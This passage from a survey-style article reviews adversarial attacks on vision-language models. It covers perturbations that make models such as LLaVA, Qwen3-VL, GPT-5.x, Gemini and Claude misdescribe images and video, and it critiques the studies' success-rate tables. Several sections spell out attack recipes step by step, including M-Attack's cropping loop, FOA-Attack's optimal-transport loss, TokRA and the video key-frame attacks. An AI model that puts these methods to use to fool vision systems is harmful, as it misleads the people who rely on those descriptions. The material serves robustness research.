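|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 97.5 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The untargeted figures agree with the LLaVA results, but the study did not test random noise of the same size, which at 51/255 might itself change some descriptions. It also counts an attack as successful when the two descriptions differ, though the second could differ without being wrong.

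The targeted column is harder to interpret, but Phi-3.5-Vision's 2% probably reflects a weak attack more than a robust model. Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust to targeted attacks and suggest studying its architecture. Yet it misdescribes 93% of the untargeted images, and its targeted rate does not rise when the budget quadruples, which suggests that the search got stuck. Fifty steps is very few for a targeted attack. Schlarmann and Hein ran theirs on OpenFlamingo for thousands, though the comparison is loose because they used the text loss and a much smaller budget.

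### Does higher clean accuracy bring robustness?

One set of results seems to contradict all this. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD with full access on LLaVA-1.5-13B and on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 VQAv2 questions. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
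| Clean | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 32.4 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

LLaVA had twice the clean accuracy of Llama but lost up to 36 points under attack, while Llama lost at most about ten. Fox and colleagues conclude that models that are accurate on ordinary benchmarks are not necessarily robust. They suggest that Llama's more elaborate link between encoder and language model, or its much larger training set, may have protected it.

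The numbers do not support much of this. Llama's accuracy rises from 32.4% to 37.4% as the budget grows from 4/255 to 128/255. A larger budget cannot make a model safer, so the search must have missed more damaging perturbations within that budget. At 255/255 the perturbation is unlimited, so the attacker can replace the photograph with a blank square or a picture of something else. LLaVA still scored 51.4% at that budget, nearly twice what Malik and colleagues measured on the smaller LLaVA under plain APGD at 8/255. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation required kept them from exploring step sizes and numbers of iterations.

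Their scoring rule also understates the damage. It accepts an answer that matches, contains or is contained in any one of the human answers, so "no" would be accepted for "snow". This probably explains why LLaVA's clean accuracy is about twelve points higher than the 75.6% under the standard rule in the VEAttack study.

The comparison between the two models is even less reliable. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama 3.2 Vision on this dataset, while Fox and colleagues measured 42.8%, which they attribute mainly to prompt formatting and similar details of their setup. In relative terms, Llama also lost more than LLaVA at every budget up to 16/255 (24% against 8% at 4/255, for example). LLaVA lost more only at budgets that would ruin the picture for a human too.

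Better evidence still supports the general claim that a higher clean score does not imply greater robustness. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scores higher than the 7-billion-parameter version when captioning clean images, but its score falls just as low under attack. FARE has a lower clean score than standard CLIP but keeps far more of it under attack.

### Why an attack on one encoder might work on another model

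All the attacks described so far use the victim's own encoder. An outsider attacking a closed model has to rely on transfer, and there is some reason to expect it to work. Many developers do not train an encoder from scratch. Mei and colleagues note that LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL combine the same type of vision backbone with different language models. If two models contain the same encoder with the same weights, a perturbation that ruins its output ruins both, whatever language model follows. If the encoders differ but learned from similar images and captions, they may still represent a dog in similar ways.

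Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on one encoder and measured how they affected the COCO caption scores of models that use a different encoder. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the two LLaVA versions and 16/255 for the other models.

| Perturbation computed on | LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
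| Standard CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Attacks that only push an image's features away from those of the clean image transfer poorly from standard CLIP. Qwen-VL lost seven points out of 138.5, even though its encoder is a larger CLIP model and the perturbation budget was four times the one that severely degrades LLaVA. Such attacks are evidently much less effective on a related encoder than on the one they were computed on.

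Perturbations computed on FARE, the adversarially trained encoder, did far more damage than those computed on standard CLIP to every model except the one that uses standard CLIP, where the CLIP perturbations had the advantage of being computed on the same encoder. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the features that the search alters in each encoder. Standard CLIP has many fragile features that other encoders don't share, and the search exploits those first. FARE lost most of them in training, so the search has to alter meaningful features that other encoders also use. When they tracked the patch vectors step by step, perturbations made for FARE moved CLIP's features a long way, while those made for CLIP hardly moved FARE's. An encoder released as a defence can therefore be a better surrogate for attacking other models.

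### M-Attack and its 90%

Attackers of closed models nearly always match a target image, because a recognisable subject gives different encoders something to agree on. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, began by looking at failures. Earlier perturbations resembled shapeless noise, and models that did notice them often replied with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". M-Attack, their alternative, repeats four operations 300 times:

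1. Cut a random piece from the altered image, covering between half and all of it, and enlarge the piece to full size. Do the same with the target image.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the two pieces in three different CLIP encoders, and average the results.
3. Change each pixel value by one step (1/255) in the direction that raises the average.
4. Clip the total change to 16/255.

Without the random cutting, the attack mostly failed on closed models. The altered image as a whole came closer to the target in the surrogates' feature space, but the perturbation suited only those three encoders. With cutting, almost any part of the image has to look like the target by itself, so the perturbations contain visible traces of the target's shapes. Rotating or shifting the image also worked fairly well, but random colour changes did not. Using one surrogate instead of three reduced success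 by about 40%.

Li and colleagues asked the victim model to caption both the altered image and the target image, had a language model rate the similarity of the two captions, and counted a rating above 0.3 as a success. On 100 images, M-Attack succeeded in 95% of cases on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Reasoning made little difference on Claude 3.7 Sonnet either, where the attack succeeded in 37% of cases without extended thinking and 35% with it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the models reason in text, after the same visual component has already misread the image.

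The 90% success rate in the paper's subtitle holds only for OpenAI's models. The rate was 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also falls as the perturbation budget shrinks. On GPT-4o it was 95% at 16/255, 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255, and on Claude 3.5 it was 1% at 4/255. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. The same study labelled each target image by hand with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least half of the keywords in 54% of cases and all of them in 13%, so the attack usually conveys the main subject but much less often the whole scene.

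### A stricter test

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) raised the threshold to 0.5, which it takes to mean that the two captions have the same subject, and used 1,000 images. Its own method, FOA-Attack, keeps M-Attack's three surrogates and its budget of 16/255 but adds a second loss for local detail. It sorts the patch vectors of each image into a few clusters and looks for the cheapest way to pair them up:

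$$L_{\text{local}} = \sum_{a,b} \pi_{ab}\,\big(1 - \cos(u_a, v_b)\big)$$

where $u_a$ and $v_b$ are cluster centres of the altered and the target image, and $\pi_{ab}$ is the share of cluster $a$ assigned to cluster $b$. The shares in each row and each column must add up to one, so no part of the target goes unused. This is an optimal transport problem, hence the "optimal alignment" of the title. The attack then adds the local loss, at a fifth of its weight, to the loss for the image as a whole.

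| Attack and test | Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, original test (100 images) | 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| M-Attack, repeated (1,000 images) | 0.5 | 60.3% | 44.8% | 6.0% |
| FOA-Attack (1,000 images) | 0.5 | 75.1% | 53.4% | 11.9% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 60% when others measured it more strictly. The threshold doesn't account for all of the difference, because the repeated attack reached 73% on a sample of 100 images.

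FOA-Attack outperforms M-Attack partly because it makes a second attempt when the first fails. It runs first with three clusters, then with five if needed. On 100 images, the first run alone succeeded against GPT-4o 76% of the time, three points more than M-Attack, and the second run raised the rate to 81%. M-Attack took 90 minutes to process the batch, while FOA-Attack took 113 minutes with the first run alone and 217 minutes with both.

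The baseline figures are equally suspect. Both studies ran AttackVLM, the 2023 method of Zhao and colleagues, against GPT-4o with the same large CLIP model as surrogate. The success rate was 2% in Li and colleagues' test and 39.7% in the FOA-Attack test, even though the latter used the stricter threshold. The two implementations must differ in some important way, and how much newer attacks have improved on AttackVLM depends on which result one trusts.

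### Closed models in 2026

Several groups have tested closed models released since then. The broadest test is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which extends FOA-Attack. The new version no longer requires every cluster to be matched, and it varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered image at each step so that the perturbation cannot depend on one encoder's response to exact pixel values. It uses five surrogates instead of three: the same three CLIP models, a small InternVL model and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The budget is still 16/255, the threshold 0.5 and the sample 1,000 pairs, with GPT-4o rating the captions. The main test covered the first six models below, and Jia and colleagues also re-ran the older attacks on these with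 the five surrogates. They added the other five models in August 2026.

| Victim model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 34.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 82.2% |
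| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 75.6% |

M-Attack has become less effective against OpenAI's newer models but more effective against Anthropic's. Its success rate fell from 60% on GPT-4o to between 22% and 29% on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, even with two more surrogates. On Anthropic's models, it rose from 6% on Claude 3.5 to 54% on Claude Opus 4.8. The extra surrogates may account for some of that rise, but Claude's early resistance clearly did not last. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports similar rates with a different attack, 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

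The language model that rates captions almost never gives unrelated ones 0.5 or more by accident. Chain of Attack, one of the weakest attacks in the test, succeeded in 0.1% of cases on average across the first six models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports average similarity ratings between 0.02 and 0.06 for four older attacks, including AttackVLM, on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Perturbations transfer to these models only when the attack is built for that purpose.

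Small samples are a more serious problem. Jia and colleagues ran some of their experiments on only 100 pairs, and all three attacks they compared scored about ten points higher there than on the full 1,000. Their own attack averaged 85.5% across the six models on the smaller set, against 75.0% on the full one. The figures from the 100-image tests of 2025 may be too high or too low by a similar amount.

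The rates are also a poor measure of how much an attack harms a correct description, because a caption that is vague or wrong in some other way counts as a failed attack. When three older attacks failed, Li and colleagues found that 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's replies and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's were vague. Closed models have no equivalent of LLaVA's clean and robust scores, so these studies can't be used to calculate a relative drop.

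Most of these attacks need a few hundred optimisation steps for every image. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) instead computes one perturbation that an attacker can add to any picture, including pictures not used to compute it. On unseen images, this perturbation beat the best earlier method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

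Ordinary image processing removes only part of the effect. On the 100-pair sample, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a median filter, which blurs away isolated pixels, lowered it to 60.5%. The best of six such defences, a neural network trained to clean images, lowered it to 58.7%.

Most of these tests send images to the models through a programming interface, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are available to any customer. All three models described a perturbed photograph of a panda as a dog, and a perturbed image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The attack worked less well on an image of a bird that was meant to be seen as a pair of scissors, where the descriptions drifted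 towards metallic or scissor-like features.

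## Which criteria fail first

A caption score or an attack success rate combines several task criteria. Zhang and colleagues scored the criteria separately for Qwen3-VL-8B, using the four questions from their dog-and-cat example. These ask for the main object, a one-sentence description, whether the false object is present, and whether the true object is present. The researchers used 469 pairs of COCO photographs, perturbing the source image in each pair to make the model respond as if it had been shown the target image. The main subjects cover 102 categories, and the two in a pair range from closely related to having almost nothing in common.

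### Matching the image token by token

Their attack, TokRA, moves the features of one image towards those of another, as M-Attack and FOA-Attack do. But FOA-Attack may match the top left of one image with the bottom right of the other, whereas TokRA matches strictly by position. It resizes the target image to the size of the source, so that visual token $i$ covers the same block of 32 × 32 pixels in both, and then minimises

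$$L = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\ f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

Here $f_s^{(i)}$ is token $i$ in stream $s$, and $N$ is the number of tokens per stream. Qwen3-VL's four streams are the visual tokens at the language model's input and the three DeepStack sets added in the language model's early layers. Together they hold everything the language model receives about the image. The attack runs for 500 steps and parameterizes the perturbation as $\delta = \varepsilon\tanh(w)$, which stays within the budget for any $w$.

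At 4/255, matching only the three DeepStack sets replaced the object completely in 50.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for matching all four streams and 12.6% for matching only the input tokens. The main version of TokRA is therefore not the strongest one that Zhang and colleagues tried, and an attacker with white-box access could do more damage at 4/255 than the headline figures indicate.

### The false object arrives before the true one leaves

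Zhang and colleagues assign each pair to one of four outcome states:

- Degeneration: at least one of the four replies is not valid language.
- Source retention: the model does not confirm that the attacker's object is present.
- Partial replacement: the model confirms the attacker's object, but fails to name it as the main object or still reports the original.
- Complete replacement: the model confirms the attacker's object, names it as the main object and denies the original.

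The one-sentence description counts only towards the check for valid language, because a free description lets the model choose what to mention.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL: confirms false object | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Difference | Qwen2.5-VL: confirms false object | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 26.3 | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 42.4 | 79.5% | 33.0% |
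| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 33.9 | 96.4% | 66.1% |

The difference column is essentially the share of pairs in partial replacement. This share rises as the perturbation size increases to 4/255, then falls as pairs shift to complete replacement, which reaches 72% at 16/255. The older Qwen2.5-VL shows the same pattern, although it has a different vision encoder and no DeepStack.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Complete replacement requires the model to confirm the false object, so it can never be more common than confirmation alone. The question about the main object is more informative. At 4/255, the model named the attacker's object in 54.2% of pairs, so in at least 26% of pairs it confirmed the object without naming it as the main one. In another 16%, it named the object but one of its two yes/no answers did not fit complete replacement, most likely because it reported that the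 original object was also there.

A plausible reason is that evidence of a cat anywhere in the image is enough for a "yes" to the cat question, while a "no" to the dog question requires that no evidence of a dog remain anywhere. Each stream holds between 256 and 512 tokens, and at a small budget the search moves many of them only part of the way. If the tokens carry traces of both animals, the model is more likely to answer "yes" to both questions. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their figures.

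Some of the confirmations are unrelated to the attack. A second attack in the same study almost never made the model name the target, yet the model confirmed the target's presence in 8.1% of pairs at 1/255. COCO photographs often show many objects, so some source images may contain the target. The 35.0% at 2/255 is therefore probably several points too high. The naming figures also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's grading, which nobody checked against human judgements.

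Some descriptions combine content from the two images into one coherent scene, like the one of a cat on the dog's stone steps. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion, and the cat example shows that it occurs even in complete replacements. Earlier research had found that when an image conflicts with the accompanying text, one of them tends to dominate, usually the text. Here the conflict is within the image, and the language model merges the two sides. The study gives examples of fusion but no count, so its frequency is unknown. Fusion makes the error harder to catch, because a reader who checks the setting will find it correct.

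### A different objective gives a different order

Zhang and colleagues compared TokRA with an attack on the model's text output, which raises the probability that the model will answer the question about the main object with the target's label, for instance "cat". This attack beat TokRA on that question but did much worse at making the model deny the original object. At 4/255 it left 44.3% of pairs in partial replacement, and its rate of complete replacement stayed near 24% from 4/255 to 16/255. Its loss doesn't refer to the original object, so lowering the loss doesn't require removing that object.

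A stopping rule may also have contributed to the plateau. The search ended as soon as the label became the model's top prediction, even if most of the budget was unused. Zhang and colleagues stopped early because further optimisation degraded the model's language, but the rule also made the effect of a larger budget hard to see.

The reverse order appeared with a version of PA-Attack that they adapted to aim at a target image. It never achieved a complete replacement.

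| Budget | Names the false object | Confirms the false object | Denies the true object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | 0.4% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.6% | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| 16/255 | 0.9% | 10.7% | 30.9% |

The original object fades, but no other object replaces it. This is good evidence that the two failures can occur separately, but weaker evidence about the objective itself. The adapted attack kept PA-Attack's step size of 4/255, which at the 4/255 budget can move a pixel from its original value to the limit in one step. It also matched only the encoder's final output and ignored the DeepStack features, which accounted for most of the effect in TokRA. An attack that used smaller steps and also matched the DeepStack features might have inserted the target.

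Untargeted attacks on the encoder also remove true objects. Mei and colleagues suggest that their attack could increase hallucination, because it roughly halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on POPE, to 42.8 at 4/255. The score is better evidence of objects going missing. POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often. If $r$ is the share of present objects that the model confirms and $f$ the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms, then

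$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

For $F_1 = 0.428$, $r$ is at most 0.54, even if the model confirms every absent object, so LLaVA must have missed about 45% or more of the objects that were in the pictures. The hallucination rate $f$ for these questions could be anything from 0 to 1.

An attack that moves an image's features towards a target tends to add the false object first, while one that moves them away from their original values can erase the true object without adding a specific false one.

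### Four kinds of question on LLaVA

TokRA did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within its 500 steps, so there are no outcome states for the model that most defence research uses. We can compare tasks instead, because Malik and colleagues ran plain APGD on undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B with four sets of questions, TextVQA, VQAv2, OKVQA and VizWiz. Many VQAv2 answers are just "yes" or "no". OKVQA requires outside knowledge as well as the picture, and VizWiz pairs photographs taken by blind people with the questions they wanted answered. The last two rows give the same model's captioning scores.

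| Dataset | Clean | 4/255 | Share kept at 4/255 | Share kept at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 75.46 | 28.40 | 37.6% | 34.9% |
| VizWiz | 43.55 | 9.83 | 22.6% | 20.5% |
| OKVQA | 56.32 | 11.72 | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| TextVQA | 42.86 | 6.20 | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.30 | 12.86 | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 79.37 | 6.29 | 7.9% | 4.7% |

VQAv2 keeps a clearly larger share of its score than the rest, and captions keep the smallest. The order of the three datasets in between is uncertain because each robust score comes from 500 images and has a standard error of more than one point, which is as large as some of the differences. OKVQA and TextVQA also swap order at 8/255.

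APGD uses the correct answer to each question, so its strength may vary by task. Mei and colleagues' attack uses neither questions nor answers, which makes it a useful check. At 4/255, it left the same model with 52% of its VQAv2 score, 27% of its TextVQA score and 6% to 8% of its caption scores. The order was the same for LLaVA-1.5-13B and OpenFlamingo, with captions far behind.

### Do guessable answers survive longer?

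One explanation is that some answers are easy to get right by luck. A model that can no longer use the image may still answer "no" correctly, but it won't guess the name on a shop sign or write a matching caption. If so, the share of its score that a model keeps under attack should depend on the type of answer, even within one dataset.

*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores needed to test this. It attacks InstructBLIP, an open model in which a small network called the Q-Former uses the question to extract features from the image and passes them to the language model. The attack pushes the Q-Former's output away from its clean value for ten randomly drawn questions, which may be unrelated to the image, and has no access to the test questions or their answers. The results at 8/255 are below. The VQAv2 scores come from 1,600 questions about 32 images, and the VizWiz scores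 from 8,000 questions, each about a different image.

| Answer type | Clean | After the attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, yes/no | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78% |
| VQAv2, number | 69.7 | 43.3 | 62% |
| VQAv2, other | 67.0 | 22.1 | 33% |
| VizWiz, yes/no | 81.7 | 59.0 | 72% |
| VizWiz, number | 28.1 | 7.8 | 28% |
| VizWiz, other | 39.1 | 9.5 | 24% |
| Captions (CIDEr) | 160.5 | 16.9 | 11% |

On both datasets, yes/no answers degrade least of the answer types and open answers most, and captions degrade even more. The VQAv2 order was the same at 4/255 and 16/255, and also under a more direct attack in which Zhang, Xie and colleagues optimised each image against all fifty of its test questions. Under that attack, accuracy was 71.1% on yes/no questions and 17.6% on open ones.

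The yes/no score under attack may reflect little information from the image, since it is close to the 71% that always answering "yes" would score on the original VQA dataset. Blind guessing scores lower on VQAv2, which pairs similar images that have different answers, but the attacked score is still much closer to guessing than the clean score of 94% is.

Mei and colleagues found that attention differs between captioning and question answering, but this can't explain why yes/no answers fail later than open answers to questions about the same photographs.

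Counting is harder to rank because number questions kept 62% of their score on VQAv2 but 28% on VizWiz under the same attack. The counts in VQAv2 are mostly small, so "2" is often a good guess, whereas the model may have to read the number in a VizWiz photograph. This would fit the guessing explanation, but the study did not separate counting from reading digits. If so, "counting" is not a single criterion with a fixed level of robustness.

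### Relations between objects

A question can also be hard because it involves more than one object. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, compared questions about single objects ("Are there any cherries or peaches in the photograph?") with questions about relations ("Is the biscuit to the left of a banana?"). They used the same kind of encoder attack as Mei and colleagues, with ten steps at 4/255. This attack does not depend on the question, so the perturbed images were identical for both kinds. Their main test was GQA, with 77,198 questions about roughly 9,400 photographs. Their two general-purpose models were LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer, 26-billion-parameter Gemma-4.

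| Model | Object questions | Share kept | Relation questions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.7% → 70.0% | 82% | 57.3% → 35.9% | 63% |
| Gemma-4 | 68.1% → 60.0% | 88% | 53.3% → 37.7% | 71% |

Two controls support the result. Random noise within the same budget changed these scores by at most a quarter of a point, so the gap is specific to the attack. Because relation questions might come with busier images, Banerjee and Saifuddin repeated the LLaVA test on 637 images that had equal numbers of relation and object questions. Relation accuracy fell by 19.3 points and object accuracy by 13.7, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.3 to 9.7 points.

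Neither control accounts for guessing. Many of the object questions ask whether something is present, and random guessing would get about half of those right. If the guessing rate were 50% for all object questions and zero for relation questions, LLaVA would have kept 56% of its margin over guessing on object questions and 63% on relation questions, which reverses the order. But the biscuit example, a relation question, is also yes/no. With object questions still at 50%, the order would flip only if the guessing rate for relation questions were below about 9% for LLaVA, or 19% for Gemma-4. This seems unlikely, so the finding for GQA probably stands, though the raw shares may exaggerate it.

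This pattern does not carry over reliably to other benchmarks. On Spatial-MM, a set of multiple-choice questions about position, Gemma-4 lost slightly more on questions about two objects than on questions about one (14.8 points against 13.2). LLaVA did the opposite, losing 1.5 points on two-object questions and 5.4 on single-object ones. Banerjee and Saifuddin describe both models as losing more on two-object questions, but for LLaVA this holds only under a second kind of attack, which limits the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Under that attack, LLaVA lost 0.95 points on two-object questions and 0.79 on single-object ones, which is too small a difference to show that either type is more vulnerable.

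Results on chest X-rays showed a similar split. On the ReXVQA benchmark, MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, lost 10.9 points when asked whether a finding was present and 14.1 when asked where it was. LLaVA lost 7.1 and 0.6 points, respectively. Gemma-4 lost 60 and 52, which left it below 18% on both, worse than random choice among four options. Because its scores were so low, they give no meaningful evidence of which criterion fails first.

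### Reading, attributes and reasoning

Reading text is among the more fragile skills in the LLaVA results, where the model kept 14.5% of its TextVQA score. Some text tasks also require a model to show where the text is. *ArmorOCR* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 pairs of clean and adversarial images, each pair sharing the same text, layout and correct bounding boxes. Intersection over union, which is 100% when the model's box matches the correct one and zero when the two don't overlap, fell from 92.1% to 74.4%. The model got worse at locating text but still found most of it. The study groups its images by the mechanism that makes the text misleading, not by perturbation budget, so these figures can't be ranked against those at 4/255.

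Attributes such as colour and size have no separate score in these comparisons. Banerjee and Saifuddin count them with objects, and the "other" category in the InstructBLIP results combines them with all remaining open answers.

The evidence on reasoning is no better. Banerjee and Saifuddin used MedXpertQA, which divides medical questions into those that mainly test understanding and those that need more complex reasoning. At 4/255, Gemma-4 lost 11.9 points on understanding and 5.3 on reasoning. The smaller drop is weak evidence that reasoning is more robust, because the answers relied little on visual information that a perturbation could remove. Each question comes with a detailed written case history, and even with clean images the models scored about as well as they did without any image.

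### No general order

The most consistent pattern is that models lose a larger share of their score on questions whose answers are hard to guess. This holds for LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and InstructBLIP, and under attacks with different objectives. On GQA, scores usually fall more for questions about relations than for questions about single objects, but this isn't true on every benchmark. Whether a model starts reporting a false object before it stops reporting the true one depends on the attack.

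Even the pattern for guessable answers weakens once the encoder is adversarially trained. With FARE in place of standard CLIP, LLaVA under plain APGD at 4/255 kept 61% of its VQAv2 score, 62% of its COCO caption score and 64% of its Flickr30k score. Caption scores, which had fallen the most in the undefended model, held up as well as VQAv2. LLaVA kept the least on TextVQA, at 50%.

A stronger attack removes this order. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, undefended LLaVA scored zero on all four question sets and almost zero on captions. It lost even the points that a lucky "no" could earn under weaker attacks. Mei and colleagues found that the same attack had already reduced the TextVQA score to zero at 4/255. The higher yes/no scores under weaker attacks therefore do not show that those answers are safe from an attacker who knows the question and has the model's weights.

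## Adversarial video

A video-language model answers questions about a series of still images, called frames. Extra frames could make the model harder to attack, because there is more true evidence to hide, or easier, because there are more pixels to change. When Zhang and colleagues ran the TokRA attack on images and video, it succeeded against Qwen3-VL on video with about a quarter of the budget it needed on images.

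### What video adds

Models rarely read every frame. In the notation of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*,

$$A = T(\phi(V),\ Q)$$

where $V$ is the video, $Q$ the question, $T$ the model and $A$ its answer. The function $\phi$ selects the frames, and it varies by model. Some models take frames at even intervals, while others look for scene changes or use a learned measure of importance. In the TokRA experiments, Qwen3-VL read ten of the 150 frames in a five-second clip. An attacker who knows $\phi$ can alter those ten and ignore the rest, but if the model then samples at a different rate, it picks up clean frames. An attacker who doesn't know $\phi$ has to alter every frame.

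Longer videos also take more computation to attack. An attack that forces the model to output a particular text has to compute gradients through all the sampled frames together, because the output depends on all of them. An attack on the encoder's features can process a few frames at a time, but a video of several minutes has thousands of frames, and searching for a separate perturbation for each one soon becomes impractical.

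Neighbouring frames usually look alike, and models can use that continuity to follow motion. Some attackers make the perturbation move with the scene so that it stays consistent from frame to frame. Others try to make the features of neighbouring frames inconsistent with each other.

Cameras and websites usually store video in compressed formats that discard fine detail, and re-encoding a file discards more. Compression may remove a perturbation that changes each colour value by only one or two steps, so an attack that works on raw frames might fail on an uploaded file.

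### One step per colour value

Zhang and colleagues used 128 pairs of clips from MSVD, a collection of short videos. The clips' main subjects came from 36 categories. Qwen3-VL combines frames in pairs before it produces visual tokens, so TokRA optimised each of the five frame pairs separately. The model then answered the four questions used for images, reworded for video.

At a budget of 1/255, or one step per colour value, the model confirmed the false target in 70.3% of pairs, and the attack achieved complete replacement in 35.9%. At 2/255, these rates rose to 90.6% and 63.3%, compared with 35.0% and 8.7% on images. About a quarter of the videos remained at partial replacement even at larger budgets.

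As with images, some of these confirmations are probably unrelated to the attack. Under the adapted PA-Attack at the same budget, the model named the target in 1.6% of video pairs but confirmed it in 16.4%. The complete-replacement rate, which has a 95% interval of about 28% to 44% with 128 pairs, is a safer figure because PA-Attack never achieved complete replacement at 1/255.

Since the image pairs came from COCO, part of the gap between images and video may come from the difference in datasets. The number of visual tokens does not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment at 2/255 with four sampling rates, computing new perturbations for each, and compared TokRA with the attack that forces the model to output a specific text.

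| Frames per second | Frames read | TokRA: complete replacement | Text attack: complete replacement | Text attack: denies the true object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 57.8% | 17.2% | 51.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 55.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 63.3% | 6.3% | 28.9% |
| 4 | 20 | 60.9% | 6.3% | 20.3% |

TokRA works about equally well on four frames and on twenty. The text attack becomes less effective as frames are added, mostly because the model keeps reporting the original object. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each frame adds evidence of that object, which the text attack has to override. The denial rates in the first two rows differ by 11 points even though both rows use the same four frames, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table may not mean much, but the fall from about 50% to 20% is larger.

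The way Qwen3-VL pairs frames may help explain the gap between images and video, though the study does not examine this. Each video token draws on two frames that the attacker can alter independently, whereas a still image fills both places in the pair. Running TokRA on single frames from the same MSVD clips would help separate this effect from that of the dataset.

The experiment also favours the attacker because Zhang and colleagues stored the perturbed frames without loss and fed them directly into the model at the sampling rate used for the attack. They did not test re-encoding, so an attack on a video-sharing site would probably need a larger perturbation budget.

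### Covering the frames an unknown model will read

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, studied attackers who know neither the victim's weights nor its sampling rule. The attackers use an image model, BLIP-2, as a surrogate. The attack divides the video into short segments and computes a perturbation for the first frame of each. These key frames make up 30% of the video. The attack then copies each perturbation onto the remaining frames in its segment.

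The loss has three parts. The first pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values, after averaging them once over time and once over each frame. The second does the same to the output of BLIP-2's Q-Former. The third pushes that output away from captions that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the test questions and their correct answers. This attacker therefore knows the questions, but a version of the attack without the captions, computed on LLaVA, was only moderately weaker.

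Huang and colleagues tested four video models, each built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, at a budget of 16/255. The scores are percentage accuracies on two sets of questions about short clips.

| Model | MSVD-QA | Relative drop | MSRVTT-QA | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9 → 34.7 | 43% | 39.6 → 28.4 | 28% |
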